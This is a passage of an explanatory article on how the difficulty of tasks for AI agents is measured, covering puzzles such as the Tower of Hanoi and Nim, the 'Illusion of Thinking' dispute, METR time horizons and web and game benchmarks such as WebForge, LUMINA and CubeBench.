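A two-part rule solves the puzzle, even though it looks hard by most of these measures. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc one peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc alone. An eleventh disc would triple the number of states and roughly double the length of the solution, but the only change to the rule would be the direction in which the smallest disc moves.

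The number of states matters to a brute-force search program, although 59,049 is tiny for a computer. Counting states is also harder than it sounds. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026), a project in which language models write game-playing programs, lists 19,700 states for tic-tac-toe. This is $3^9$, rounded, the number of ways to fill nine squares with a cross, a nought or a blank, and it includes a board of nine crosses. Only 5,478 boards can arise in play. The gap is far larger in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games that come without instructions. Its screen has 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so it could in principle show about 10<sup>4932</sup> different pictures, but a game uses almost none of them.

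Choices per step are hard to count for the same reason. Peng and colleagues give up to six for the Tower of Hanoi, one for each ordered pair of pegs, but at most three are legal at any time. An ARC-AGI-3 game can offer five keys, an undo button and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. The useful number is how many choices look reasonable, which depends on the player. If the screen shows four buttons, a player who recognises them has about four clicks worth considering, while one who doesn't has thousands.

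### Solution length and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shortest solution length avoids most of these counting problems, which may be why HORIZON and many other benchmarks use it. But it doesn't measure how hard the next step is to find. A four-digit combination lock has a shortest solution length of one, because entering the right code opens it, yet someone who doesn't know the code needs about 5,000 tries on average. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, but a player who knows the rule never has to search.

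In June 2025, this measure was at the centre of a dispute about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested such models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They chose puzzles because adding a disc or a piece lengthens the solution by a known amount. The models had to write out every move in a single answer. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but it failed with ten, often making its first mistake around move 100. Including the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses beyond a certain complexity.

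However, each extra disc also doubles the number of moves that the model must write without error. Under the compounding formula $p^n$, a model with a step accuracy of 99.9% would solve the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time, even though no single move is harder. A small, constant error rate would therefore also produce a collapse. Puzzle length and output length rose together in these experiments, so the scores alone can't separate a failure to reason from a failure to write a long list correctly.

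Lawsen (2025) made several objections in a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*:

- Models sometimes stopped on purpose, explaining that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long.
- In the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of people cross in a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the graders counted these cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, models did well even with 15 discs.

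The point about output length is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens, the ten-disc solution needs some 10,000, and the models had up to 64,000. The limit would rule out a full answer only at about 13 discs or more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated some of the tests and let models give their solutions in stages, but they still struggled at around eight discs. The objection about river crossing held up, because models in the same study handled more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

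The original results also show that solution length cannot be used to compare difficulty between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at a river crossing that takes 11.

Later systems have gone far beyond ten discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move, and several calls voted on each move. The prompt contained the rule, so the experiment tested whether the system could carry out a plan, much like the running totals of Sinha and colleagues. In Sinha and colleagues' study, GPT-5 could usually complete about twice as many additions in one answer as the ten-disc solution has moves.

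Models still differed in how well they wrote programs for the puzzle. Peng and colleagues had 18 models from 2024 and 2025 write these programs in five rounds. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs had the best average rank, 3.4, and Mercury-Coder's came last every time.

### Nested decisions and hidden information

Another way to measure difficulty is to count how many decisions depend on earlier ones, as HORIZON does with depth. But the count can change with how the solution is described. One can solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi by solving a nine-disc problem, making a single move and solving another nine-disc problem, splitting up each nine-disc problem in the same way. This solution is ten levels deep, but the two-part rule produces the same moves with no nesting. A fair measure would use the simplest description of a solution, but nobody knows how to find that for an ordinary website.

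Hidden information makes a task harder without necessarily making it longer. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, try to measure it for household robots. They take the shortest sequence of actions that completes a task and derive three numbers from it:

- the most steps for which the agent has to remember a fact, from seeing it to last using it;
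- the most actions needed to uncover a fact that is out of view at the start, such as what is inside a drawer;
- the number of relevant facts that change during the task, for example because someone moves an object.

If a lipstick is in a closed drawer, the second number is 1. But the shortest sequence is calculated for an agent that already knows which drawer to open. If the lipstick is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, the number is still 1, while an agent that doesn't know which one would open 2.5 drawers on average.

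Wang and Li then tested 15 models on 84 scenes, such as a cluttered desk or a home with several rooms. In the main tests, the models received text descriptions of the objects in view instead of camera images. Each scene had a basic version and six versions with a disturbance, which gave 8,820 runs in all. Success on each scene, averaged over all the models, correlated only moderately with the length of the shortest solution and the number of subgoals.

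This is weaker evidence against solution length than it seems, because the scenes were too similar in length for it to predict much, with an average of 21.7 actions and a spread of about 5.4. Two other measures did better. The share of attempted actions that the environment allowed correlated at 0.69 with success on tabletop tasks, and the share of repeated actions correlated at −0.71 with success on indoor tasks. But both describe how agents behaved, so a designer can't calculate them before running any agents. It is also unsurprising that agents repeat themselves more in scenes where they fail more.

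The disturbances provide better evidence because each slightly altered scene can be compared with its original. Hiding an object behind or inside something during the task lowered success by 10.4 percentage points on tabletops and 4.4 points indoors. Adding an extra object to put away lowered it by 4.3 and 1.2 points, and the other four disturbances, such as making an action fail, changed it by less than 3 points. Hiding an object probably also adds a step or two, so it doesn't test the effect of hidden information alone. Several small models failed nearly every task in every version, so their scores could barely fall, and the effect on capable models may be larger than the averages.

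### Random play

A designer can also measure how often an agent succeeds by acting at random. For a small environment, a program can calculate this exactly. The ARC Prize Foundation uses one that starts from a level's opening state, tries every action and records each new state as a point and each action as a link between points. If two routes lead to the same state, the program merges them. The result is a map of the level, called a state graph. If $A(s)$ is the set of available actions in state $s$, and action $a$ leads to state $s_a$, then the chance of winning from $s$ by random play is

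$$P(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|} \sum_{a \in A(s)} P(s_a)$$

where $P$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Solving these equations together gives the chance of winning from the start. For the first level of one public game, it is exactly 1 in 355. If a level is too large to map completely, the partial map still gives upper and lower limits.

The foundation allows random play to win at most once in 10,000 attempts, though first levels can be easier because they work as tutorials. Its developers also run a million random actions on each game and require that these complete none of the later levels. These checks show that an agent is very unlikely to get through by luck, which matters for a game with few buttons.

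They are a much weaker measure of how hard a game is for an agent that thinks. A player choosing random legal moves would need about 14.6 million moves on average to finish the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, compared with about 5,000 tries for the combination lock. By this measure the puzzle is nearly 3,000 times as hard, but the lock is harder for someone who knows the puzzle's two-part rule and doesn't know the lock's code.

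Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested whether random play can at least put similar tasks in the right order. They examined two measures from reinforcement learning, the field in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Both use neural networks with random weights, which play many rounds without learning anything. The first measure, policy information capacity (PIC), is

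$$\mathrm{PIC} = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward in a round, $\Theta$ is the network's weights, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If knowing the weights makes the reward much easier to predict, the player's behaviour matters a lot and the task counts as easy. If every network gets the same reward, PIC is zero and the task counts as hard. The second measure, POIC, uses whether the player did as well as possible instead of the reward.

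The test tasks, in which a simulated robot arm has to reach a target, had a known order of difficulty. An arm with two links and two joints is harder to control than one with a single link and joint, and a longer link magnifies small errors. A dense reward, which the arm earns for getting closer, makes learning easier than a sparse reward, which depends only on reaching the target. Nkhumise and colleagues confirmed this order by training a standard learning algorithm on all six combinations of arm and reward, then ran 10,000 random networks on each. A higher value should mean an easier task.

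| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC, dense | POIC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1.00 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

Both measures rank the arms correctly under sparse rewards. Under dense rewards, PIC reverses the order, rating the two-link arm easiest. POIC rates the longer one-link arm as easier than the shorter one, and the two-link arm as easier with a sparse reward than with a dense one. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the random networks cover too little of what a trained agent could do, and note that neither measure accounts for learning. Six reaching tasks are a small sample, but a measure that rates a two-joint arm as easier than a one-joint arm is unlikely to rank websites reliably.

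### Human time

The time people take on tasks can put the difficulty of a software bug, a puzzle and a shopping task on the same scale, because people can attempt all three. For example, in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the one-round predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds per task on the first and about 300 seconds on the second. By this measure, ARC-AGI-2 is ten times as hard, although its tasks use the same kind of grid.

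METR, whose data Ord and Hamilton analysed, has done the most to turn human time into a scale for agents. It pays people with relevant skills to do tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability that the agent completes a task that takes people a time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the chess-style rating described earlier. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $\beta$ is almost exactly 1.

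In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

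METR has several doubts about its own scale. The main one, mentioned in the title of its November report, is that long horizons are hard to measure. Measuring a horizon of 27 hours requires many tasks that take skilled people several days, and testers have to pay people to do them. METR was already short of long tasks in February 2026, when it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. It called the result extremely noisy because its tasks were nearly saturated. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what people do at work, although METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

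METR also warns that a 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. An agent may finish a task much faster than a person. The people METR timed were also usually new to the task. An employee who already knew the code might take half as long, which would halve both the task's length and the agent's measured horizon.

Even a precise horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which grades agents against human action counts, even though people can finish most of its games in a few minutes. The model's horizon on software tasks was hundreds of times longer than that. Human time can also reflect tedium. A person spends almost all of the 17 minutes needed for the Tower of Hanoi moving discs, which a program does in a fraction of a second.

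### Raising difficulty by hand and by rule

Without a reliable measure of difficulty, designers make changes that they expect to make an environment harder and then check the results. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation did this by hand in a small game studio it set up, where each developer usually worked on three or four games at once. Each game needs several mechanics, and later levels have to combine ideas from earlier ones. The studio considered it a design mistake to only scale up a single mechanic, for example by following a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi with an eleven-disc one.

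The studio also checked that new games were different enough from the others. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. Building environments this carefully takes time. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, took about 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or 17 hours per task.

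Rules with adjustable settings take much less work. TextWorld generates text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "go south" to move between rooms and handle objects. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) uses it to vary the number of rooms and objects while keeping every quest four steps long. The paper tests a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters before and after training it on such games by trial and error.

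| Rooms | Objects | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17% | 88% |
| 8 | 3 | 7% | 68% |
| 2 | 12 | 8% | 54% |
| 8 | 12 | 3% | 51% |

Success before training fell to less than a fifth of its original level, although the quests did not get longer. More rooms and objects mean more places to search and more things to keep track of, which solution length does not measure. The drop may be slightly smaller than the table suggests, because the figures for the smallest game match those Wang and Ammanabrolu report elsewhere for a budget of 16 steps, not the 12 they state. With 12 steps, the model scored 15% on that game before training and 80% after.

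Changing the step budget is one way to set an environment's difficulty. On the smallest game, the trained model succeeded 55% of the time with 6 steps and 88% with 16. Quadrupling the number of objects had about as large an effect.

Before training, extra rooms and extra objects lowered the model's score about equally, but afterwards extra objects lowered it more. A model trained only on games with eight rooms and three objects scored 51% on the largest games, the same as a model trained on the largest games, while a model trained on the smallest games scored 27%. The difficulty of a game therefore depends on what the agent has practised, even when the game's settings are fixed.

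A similar problem appears with real software. Wang and Ammanabrolu sorted programming tasks by the number of lines in the reference solution. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.8% on tasks with short and medium solutions and 1.8% on those with long ones. After training, it scored 7.2% on short, 10.9% on medium and 9.6% on long, so it now did worst on the tasks with the shortest solutions. These later scores don't support Wang and Ammanabrolu's interpretation that their measures capture real complexity. The test set had few tasks, so the order could also be due to chance.

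*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to raise several measures of difficulty at once across five versions of each of 25 browser games. The second level has a larger playing area than the first and adds a simple constraint. The third enlarges the playing area to its standard size, the fourth adds a new mechanism such as locks and keys, and the fifth enlarges the area again and adds conditions such as a move limit. The shortest solution length, the average number of legal moves and the number of rules must rise overall from level to level, and a player must be able to discover every rule by interacting with the game.

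Agents in this test explore a game through screenshots and clicks, then write a program that copies it. They do not have to win the game. Language models grade the copy on its rules and appearance, and the scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 15.5 |
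| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.2 | 16.2 | 11.0 |

The five levels made a large difference to the weaker models and almost none to the best one. GPT-5.5 scored 37.0 at level 4 and did better at level 5. This may be partly because solution length measures how hard a game is to win, and an agent can copy the rules of a sliding puzzle without solving it. The rule-based settings are still useful because Qiao and colleagues can trace each increase to a particular change, but the next level may not be harder for the task at hand.

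### Websites written by models

Websites are harder to generate by rule than text adventures, because a believable online shop needs pages, pictures, products and forms that work together. Yuan and colleagues argue that web benchmarks have had to trade off realism, repeatability and scale. Live websites change, as Mind2Web's outdated tasks showed, and WebArena's copies lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web. Both approaches need a lot of manual work, which limits the number of tasks.

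WebForge tries to get around this by having language models do all the work in four stages. One agent plans a task and the website for it, and a second builds the site, using real product data, images and text from the web. A third checks the site and adds nuisances such as pop-up adverts and slow loading. The last agent follows the intended solution in a browser to check that it works. The finished site is a set of files that anyone can open in a browser, so every tester gets the same site. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed the final check.

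The planning agent controls difficulty through seven settings, each at level 1, 2 or 3. One of the examples is to choose a date for a wedding at a garden venue in May 2026 and book it for 80 guests. The user wants a date in one of the two cheaper price bands, with the white roses in full bloom, and preferably a Saturday. The plan for this task has these settings:

| Setting | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
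| Page changes from start to finish | 3 | Eight, from the home page to the confirmation |
| Options to compare on one page | 2 | Five venues in the search results |
| Actions on one page | 2 | A form for the date, guests, catering and contact name |
| Reliance on images | 3 | A colour-coded price calendar and a chart of flowering times |
| Density of information | 2 | A 10% service fee that appears away from the prices |
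| Reasoning and calculation | 3 | Combining the two charts and working out the total |
| Risk of irreversible actions | 2 | A booking, with a page to review it first |

The cheaper dates begin on 15 May and the roses are in full bloom from 13 to 19 May, so the only suitable Saturday is 16 May. The venue costs $3,200 and the catering $7,200, and the service fee brings the total to $11,440. The intended solution takes 17 steps. A task counts as hard overall if it has at least two settings at level 3 and at least two at level 2. An easy task has no settings at level 3 and at most two at level 2.

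Across 14 model set-ups, average success was 73.9% on easy tasks, 54.8% on medium ones and 28.1% on hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 86.4%, 82.1% and 58.0%. The difficulty levels therefore work as the designers intended for these models, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

It is harder to tell which settings matter. Success also fell as each individual setting increased, which Yuan and colleagues say confirms that each one contributes independently. But the rules for easy and hard tasks tend to raise several settings together. The average correlation between two settings is 0.495, and between page changes and reasoning it is 0.754. If tasks with many page changes also need more reasoning, success will fall as page changes increase even if page changes do not make tasks harder. Hard tasks also took longer, with Gemini 3 Pro averaging about 12 actions on easy tasks and 45 on hard ones.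 A cleaner test would change one setting at a time and keep the rest of the task the same, as Wang and Li did with their disturbances.

A generated website can also be hard because it is broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 6,842 tasks on 500 websites that a language model had written in one go. They found 12.4 defects per site on average, such as dead links, missing buttons, and products whose details differ from page to page. Missing buttons and other gaps in a workflow were less common than most defects but the most likely to make a task impossible. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, so a perfect agent would have failed more than half. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% were feasible.

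WebForge's browser check should catch many such faults, but the checking agent is given the solution, so it can follow a route that the instructions don't make clear. Fifteen of the 301 easy tasks were not solved by any of the 14 set-ups, and some of these tasks may be faulty. Some of the 69 unsolved hard tasks may be faulty too, and faults there would be harder to notice because designers expect failures.

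WebForge delivers repeatability and scale, but its realism is limited. The sites have no server behind them, so they can't include live prices, several users editing the same document or a database that other people are changing. They are also small. Yuan and colleagues say a generated shop has tens to hundreds of products, so an agent could look at every one, which it couldn't do in WebArena's far larger shop.

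## Scoring agents where the best strategy is known

In some small games, a grader can judge each of an agent's moves, because the rules are simple enough for a person or a program to work out the best move in every position. On most websites, a grader can check the final result, such as whether the agent made the right booking, but can't tell whether a given click was a good choice.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several heaps. In the version described here, the game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever takes the last stone loses.

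To find out who is winning, write each heap in binary and add up the columns without carrying, so that a column with an even number of ones gives 0 and a column with an odd number gives 1. Mathematicians write this kind of addition as ⊕ and call the result the Nim-sum:

$$001 \oplus 011 \oplus 101 \oplus 111 = 000$$

A player who moves when the Nim-sum is zero loses against perfect play. Each move changes exactly one heap, so at least one column changes and the sum is no longer zero. The opponent can then always bring it back to zero. In the endgame, a player who leaves only heaps of one stone must instead leave an odd number of them. The Nim-sum of 1, 3, 5, 7 is zero, so whoever goes first from there loses against perfect play.

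Suppose the opponent goes first and takes three stones from the heap of seven, leaving 1, 3, 5, 4:

$$001 \oplus 011 \oplus 101 \oplus 100 = 011$$

The sum is now 3. To bring it back to zero, the player must change a heap of size $h$ to $h \oplus 3$. That would turn the 1 into a 2, the 5 into a 6 and the 4 into a 7, but players can't add stones. The only winning reply is therefore to remove the whole heap of 3, which leaves 1, 5, 4 with a sum of zero. The other 12 legal moves all lose.

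If the opponent had taken only one stone from the heap of seven, the player could win by taking one stone from the heap of 1, 3 or 5. A grader that uses the Nim-sum would accept all three moves. Mind2Web's grader compares each action with a recording, so it would accept only the move that the recorded player chose.

In a puzzle with one player, a solver can also measure wasted actions. If $d(s)$ is the shortest solution length from state $s$, an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ wastes

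$$w = 1 + d(s') - d(s)$$

actions. A good move brings the goal one action closer, so $w = 0$. In the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, moving the smallest disc to the right peg first leaves 1,022 moves. Moving it to the wrong peg leaves 1,023, which wastes one action. If a move makes the goal unreachable, $w$ is infinite. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) has puzzles of both kinds. In Bolt Unscrew, a legal move can make the level unsolvable without any warning, whereas in Rush Hour a poor move only lengthens the route. An agent that ruins a level and one that runs out of steps both score zero, but they have made quite different mistakes.

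Knowing the best move also helps to tell a planning error from a slip. Deciding to take one stone from the heap of five is a planning error, while deciding to clear the heap of three but sending a command that names the wrong heap is a slip. A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how it chose its move, so a better test is to give it the right move as a hint and see which failures remain.

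### Grading every move

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026) graded nine models move by move on tic-tac-toe and Nim. Each model played 100 games of each, going first in half of them, against a program that uses minimax, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks a move with the best guaranteed result. A model's move counted as optimal if minimax could have chosen it. Rada and Lisý left out positions in which all legal moves were equally good, such as the opening position in Nim, where every move loses.

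A perfect player draws all 100 games of tic-tac-toe and wins the 50 games of Nim in which it goes second. The table lists six of the nine models.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe: optimal moves | Tic-tac-toe: draws | Nim: optimal moves | Nim: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 95.5% | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 99.3% | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 100% | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 100% | 50 |
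| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 100% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 100% | 50 |

The tic-tac-toe figures work out to about two graded moves per game. One mistake against a perfect opponent loses the game, so with 88% accuracy per move, GPT-5 nano should draw about 77% of its games, and it drew 76%. Rada and Lisý suggest that Nim is easier for models because the best move follows from a short calculation, while tic-tac-toe requires spotting threats on a board.

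Both games are so well known that a model might have memorised the right moves. To test this, Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 15. Another version tells a story about crossing a river in three jumps. Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises made little difference. This is true of the strongest models, but on the river story Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 95.6% to 70.3% and Qwen 3.5 from 94.9% to 72.1%. Still, recognising the game didn't seem essential. In a version with 5 added to every number, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries but chose 99.1% of its moves correctly.

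Grading moves against perfect play misses some of what makes a good player. Rada and Lisý also tested the models against a fallible program, where GPT-5.4 won 86 of 100 games of Nim and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100. In half of these games the model went first, from a position that is lost in theory. Every move from such a position has the same minimax value, but some are harder for a fallible opponent to answer correctly. Choosing those moves may explain part of the gap between the two models, which doesn't appear in the move grades.

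### LUMINA: hints that are known to be right

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (January 2026) used exact hints in *LUMINA* to find out which skill holds agents back. They built three environments in which a program generates the tasks and can compute the best actions at any moment.

- In ListWorld, the agent shortens a list to match a target by removing one item at a time, from left to right. To turn [4, 7, 9, 2, 5] into [4, 9, 5], it first removes the item at position 1 (counting from 0). The 2 then moves from position 3 to position 2. An agent that forgets this removes the 5 and can't get it back.
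- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching tree for a node with a certain value. It can only ask for the children of a node, so it has to remember which branches it hasn't opened yet.
- In GridWorld, the agent walks across a square grid to a goal and avoids holes, which cost extra. It gets the whole map at the start.

A program that has the answer then gives the agent up to three kinds of help at each turn. The planning hint describes a small task for that turn that is part of an optimal solution. The state-tracking hint describes the current situation exactly, such as the agent's position or the contents of the list. History pruning deletes the record of earlier turns, which is safe only if the state-tracking hint replaces it. This gives six possible combinations, including no help.

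Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their built-in reasoning mode was off because it had hit token limits and lowered scores in early trials. They tested Gemma 3 and GPT-4o only on ListWorld. All of these models are small or old, with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 dating from the first half of 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024.

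Without hints, the models did well on short tasks, but their success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. Even where the success rate was almost zero, step accuracy stayed above 60%. This gap arises because errors compound, so an agent with 60% step accuracy gets ten steps in a row right only 0.6% of the time. The gap was largest in ListWorld, where a single wrong removal makes the agent fail the task.

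| Environment | Hint that helped most | Other hints |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | History pruning | Planning helped little |
| TreeWorld | State tracking | |
| GridWorld | Planning | State tracking made little difference, and pruning did harm |

These differences make sense given what each environment demands. In ListWorld, it is obvious which items to remove, and the hard part is working out their positions after several removals. A hint to remove the 2 next would not tell the agent where the 2 is, so most ListWorld failures are errors in carrying out a plan. In TreeWorld, the agent has to backtrack to branches it passed much earlier, so an exact list of what it knows is useful.

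The results also depended on model size. Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks so that every model started from a similar success rate. Planning hints then helped all sizes about equally, and state tracking helped larger models more. Pruning helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but hurt the 14- and 32-billion ones, and GPT-4o also began to do worse with it in ListWorld. Since pruning's effect reversed between 8 and 14 billion parameters, we can't infer from these results which hint would help a leading model of late 2026.

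### CubeBench: difficulty as distance from the solution

The Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, far too many to list, but good solver programs can still find a shortest solution. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to set difficulty exactly. A cube has depth $d$ if the solver finds a solution of $d$ moves and proves that there is none of $d - 1$ moves. The benchmark has five cubes at each of eight depths: 1 to 4, which count as short, and 8, 12, 16 and 20, which count as long.

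The agent receives a Rubik's Cube as a string of 54 letters, one for each sticker, or as an image. It has 20 steps and 30 minutes, and in each step it can write a program that makes any number of turns. When given the letters, GPT-5 solved 75% of the short problems, and the next best models, Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b, solved 20%. Every model scored zero on the long problems in every format. A small neural network trained only on the cube also solved 75% of the short problems and none of the long ones.

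GPT-5 relied mostly on search. It made about 86,000 turns on average for short problems, which need at most four. With six faces and three ways to turn each, there are about 105,000 sequences of four turns but 11 billion of eight, so a search that works at depth 4 is impractical at depth 8 unless it can rule out most sequences early. When Gao and colleagues made the models list their moves instead of writing programs, GPT-5's score fell to 25%.

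Gao and colleagues also report a move ratio, the number of turns an agent made divided by the fewest needed. GPT-5's ratio on short problems was about 27,000. The ratio includes failed attempts, so a value near 1 can be misleading. Grok-4's ratio on long problems was 0.97, but it solved none of them and stopped early. The solver also seems to count a half turn as one move, while the agent has to make two quarter turns, so even a perfect agent could score above 1.

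Gao and colleagues then gave three of the models a solver as a tool. One version required the agent to reorder the 54 letters first, and the other accepted them as they were. The table lists success on short problems, then on long ones.

| Model | No solver | Solver, letters to rearrange | Solver, letters as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% / 0% | 95% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% / 0% | 70% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
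| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% / 0% | 35% / 85% | 100% / 100% |

The solver does the same job as LUMINA's planning hint. It removed every failure when the models were given the whole cube as letters, so the main obstacle there was planning. When the models were given images that showed only one corner of the cube, all three scored zero even with a solver, because they couldn't work out the whole cube from partial views.

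These are 2025 models, so the zeros on long problems may not hold for the leading agents of late 2026.

Exact distances can also be used to grade single moves. *Cube Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, gives a model four possible turns, and the right answer is the one that leaves the cube closest to solved.

### Why ordinary tasks have no such yardstick

Most tasks people want agents to do have many equally good routes. A web form with five fields can be filled out in 120 orders, all equally short, and a fair grader has to accept every one. Rakhsha and colleagues use generated games partly because listing all the best routes through a realistic task by hand is impractical.

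Hidden information makes it harder to determine the best action. A household robot looking for a lipstick may reasonably open the wrong drawer first, but a solver with access to the lipstick's location would count that step as wasted. Fair scoring would have to compare each action with the best one based only on what the agent had seen so far.

Even with complete information, computing the best plan can be infeasible. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a very simple form of planning, where a state is a list of facts that are either true or false, and an action requires certain facts to hold and then changes some facts. With $n$ facts there are up to $2^n$ states. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each action requires only two facts and changes only two. Deciding whether a plan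 of at most $k$ steps exists is also PSPACE-complete.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists don't expect that a fast general method for solving them exists, although Bylander notes that nobody had proved this. One reason they are difficult is that a problem with a short description can have a very long solution, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

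In some tasks, finding a plan is easy but finding the best one is hard. An agent can always rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks. Finding the fewest moves is NP-hard, according to earlier work that Bylander cites, so no known method stays fast for all large cases. The same is true of Rubik's Cubes with more than three layers. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of $2.37+o(1)$ of Optimal* (2026) presents a method that, for very large cubes, needs at most about 2.37 times as many moves as the shortest solution. In tasks like these, a grader can check whether an agent succeeded but may not be able to tell exactly how many moves it wasted.

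Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the corresponding results for Markov decision processes, which are formal models of an agent and its environment. If the agent can observe the whole state, a computer can find the optimal strategy in time polynomial in the number of states. That number grows quickly, however, and 20 yes-or-no facts already give about a million states. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that there is most likely no efficient way even to carry out an optimal strategy step by step, however much computing is done in advance. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the hidden-state problem, fast methods are unlikely to guarantee a strategy that is even close to the best.

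These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out an exact answer for a particular task. A programmer could probably compute the best route through a small booking form in an afternoon. But they mean that no one should expect a general program that takes any environment and returns the best action at every step.

### Does skill at small solved games carry over?

Skill at single moves seems to carry over to whole games of the same kind. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on single tic-tac-toe positions, then tested it on complete games. Before training, the model lost 121 of 160 games by giving an illegal or unreadable move. After training, it never lost that way, made the best move 77% of the time in completed games, and drew all 16 games against a small, fast model from a leading developer.

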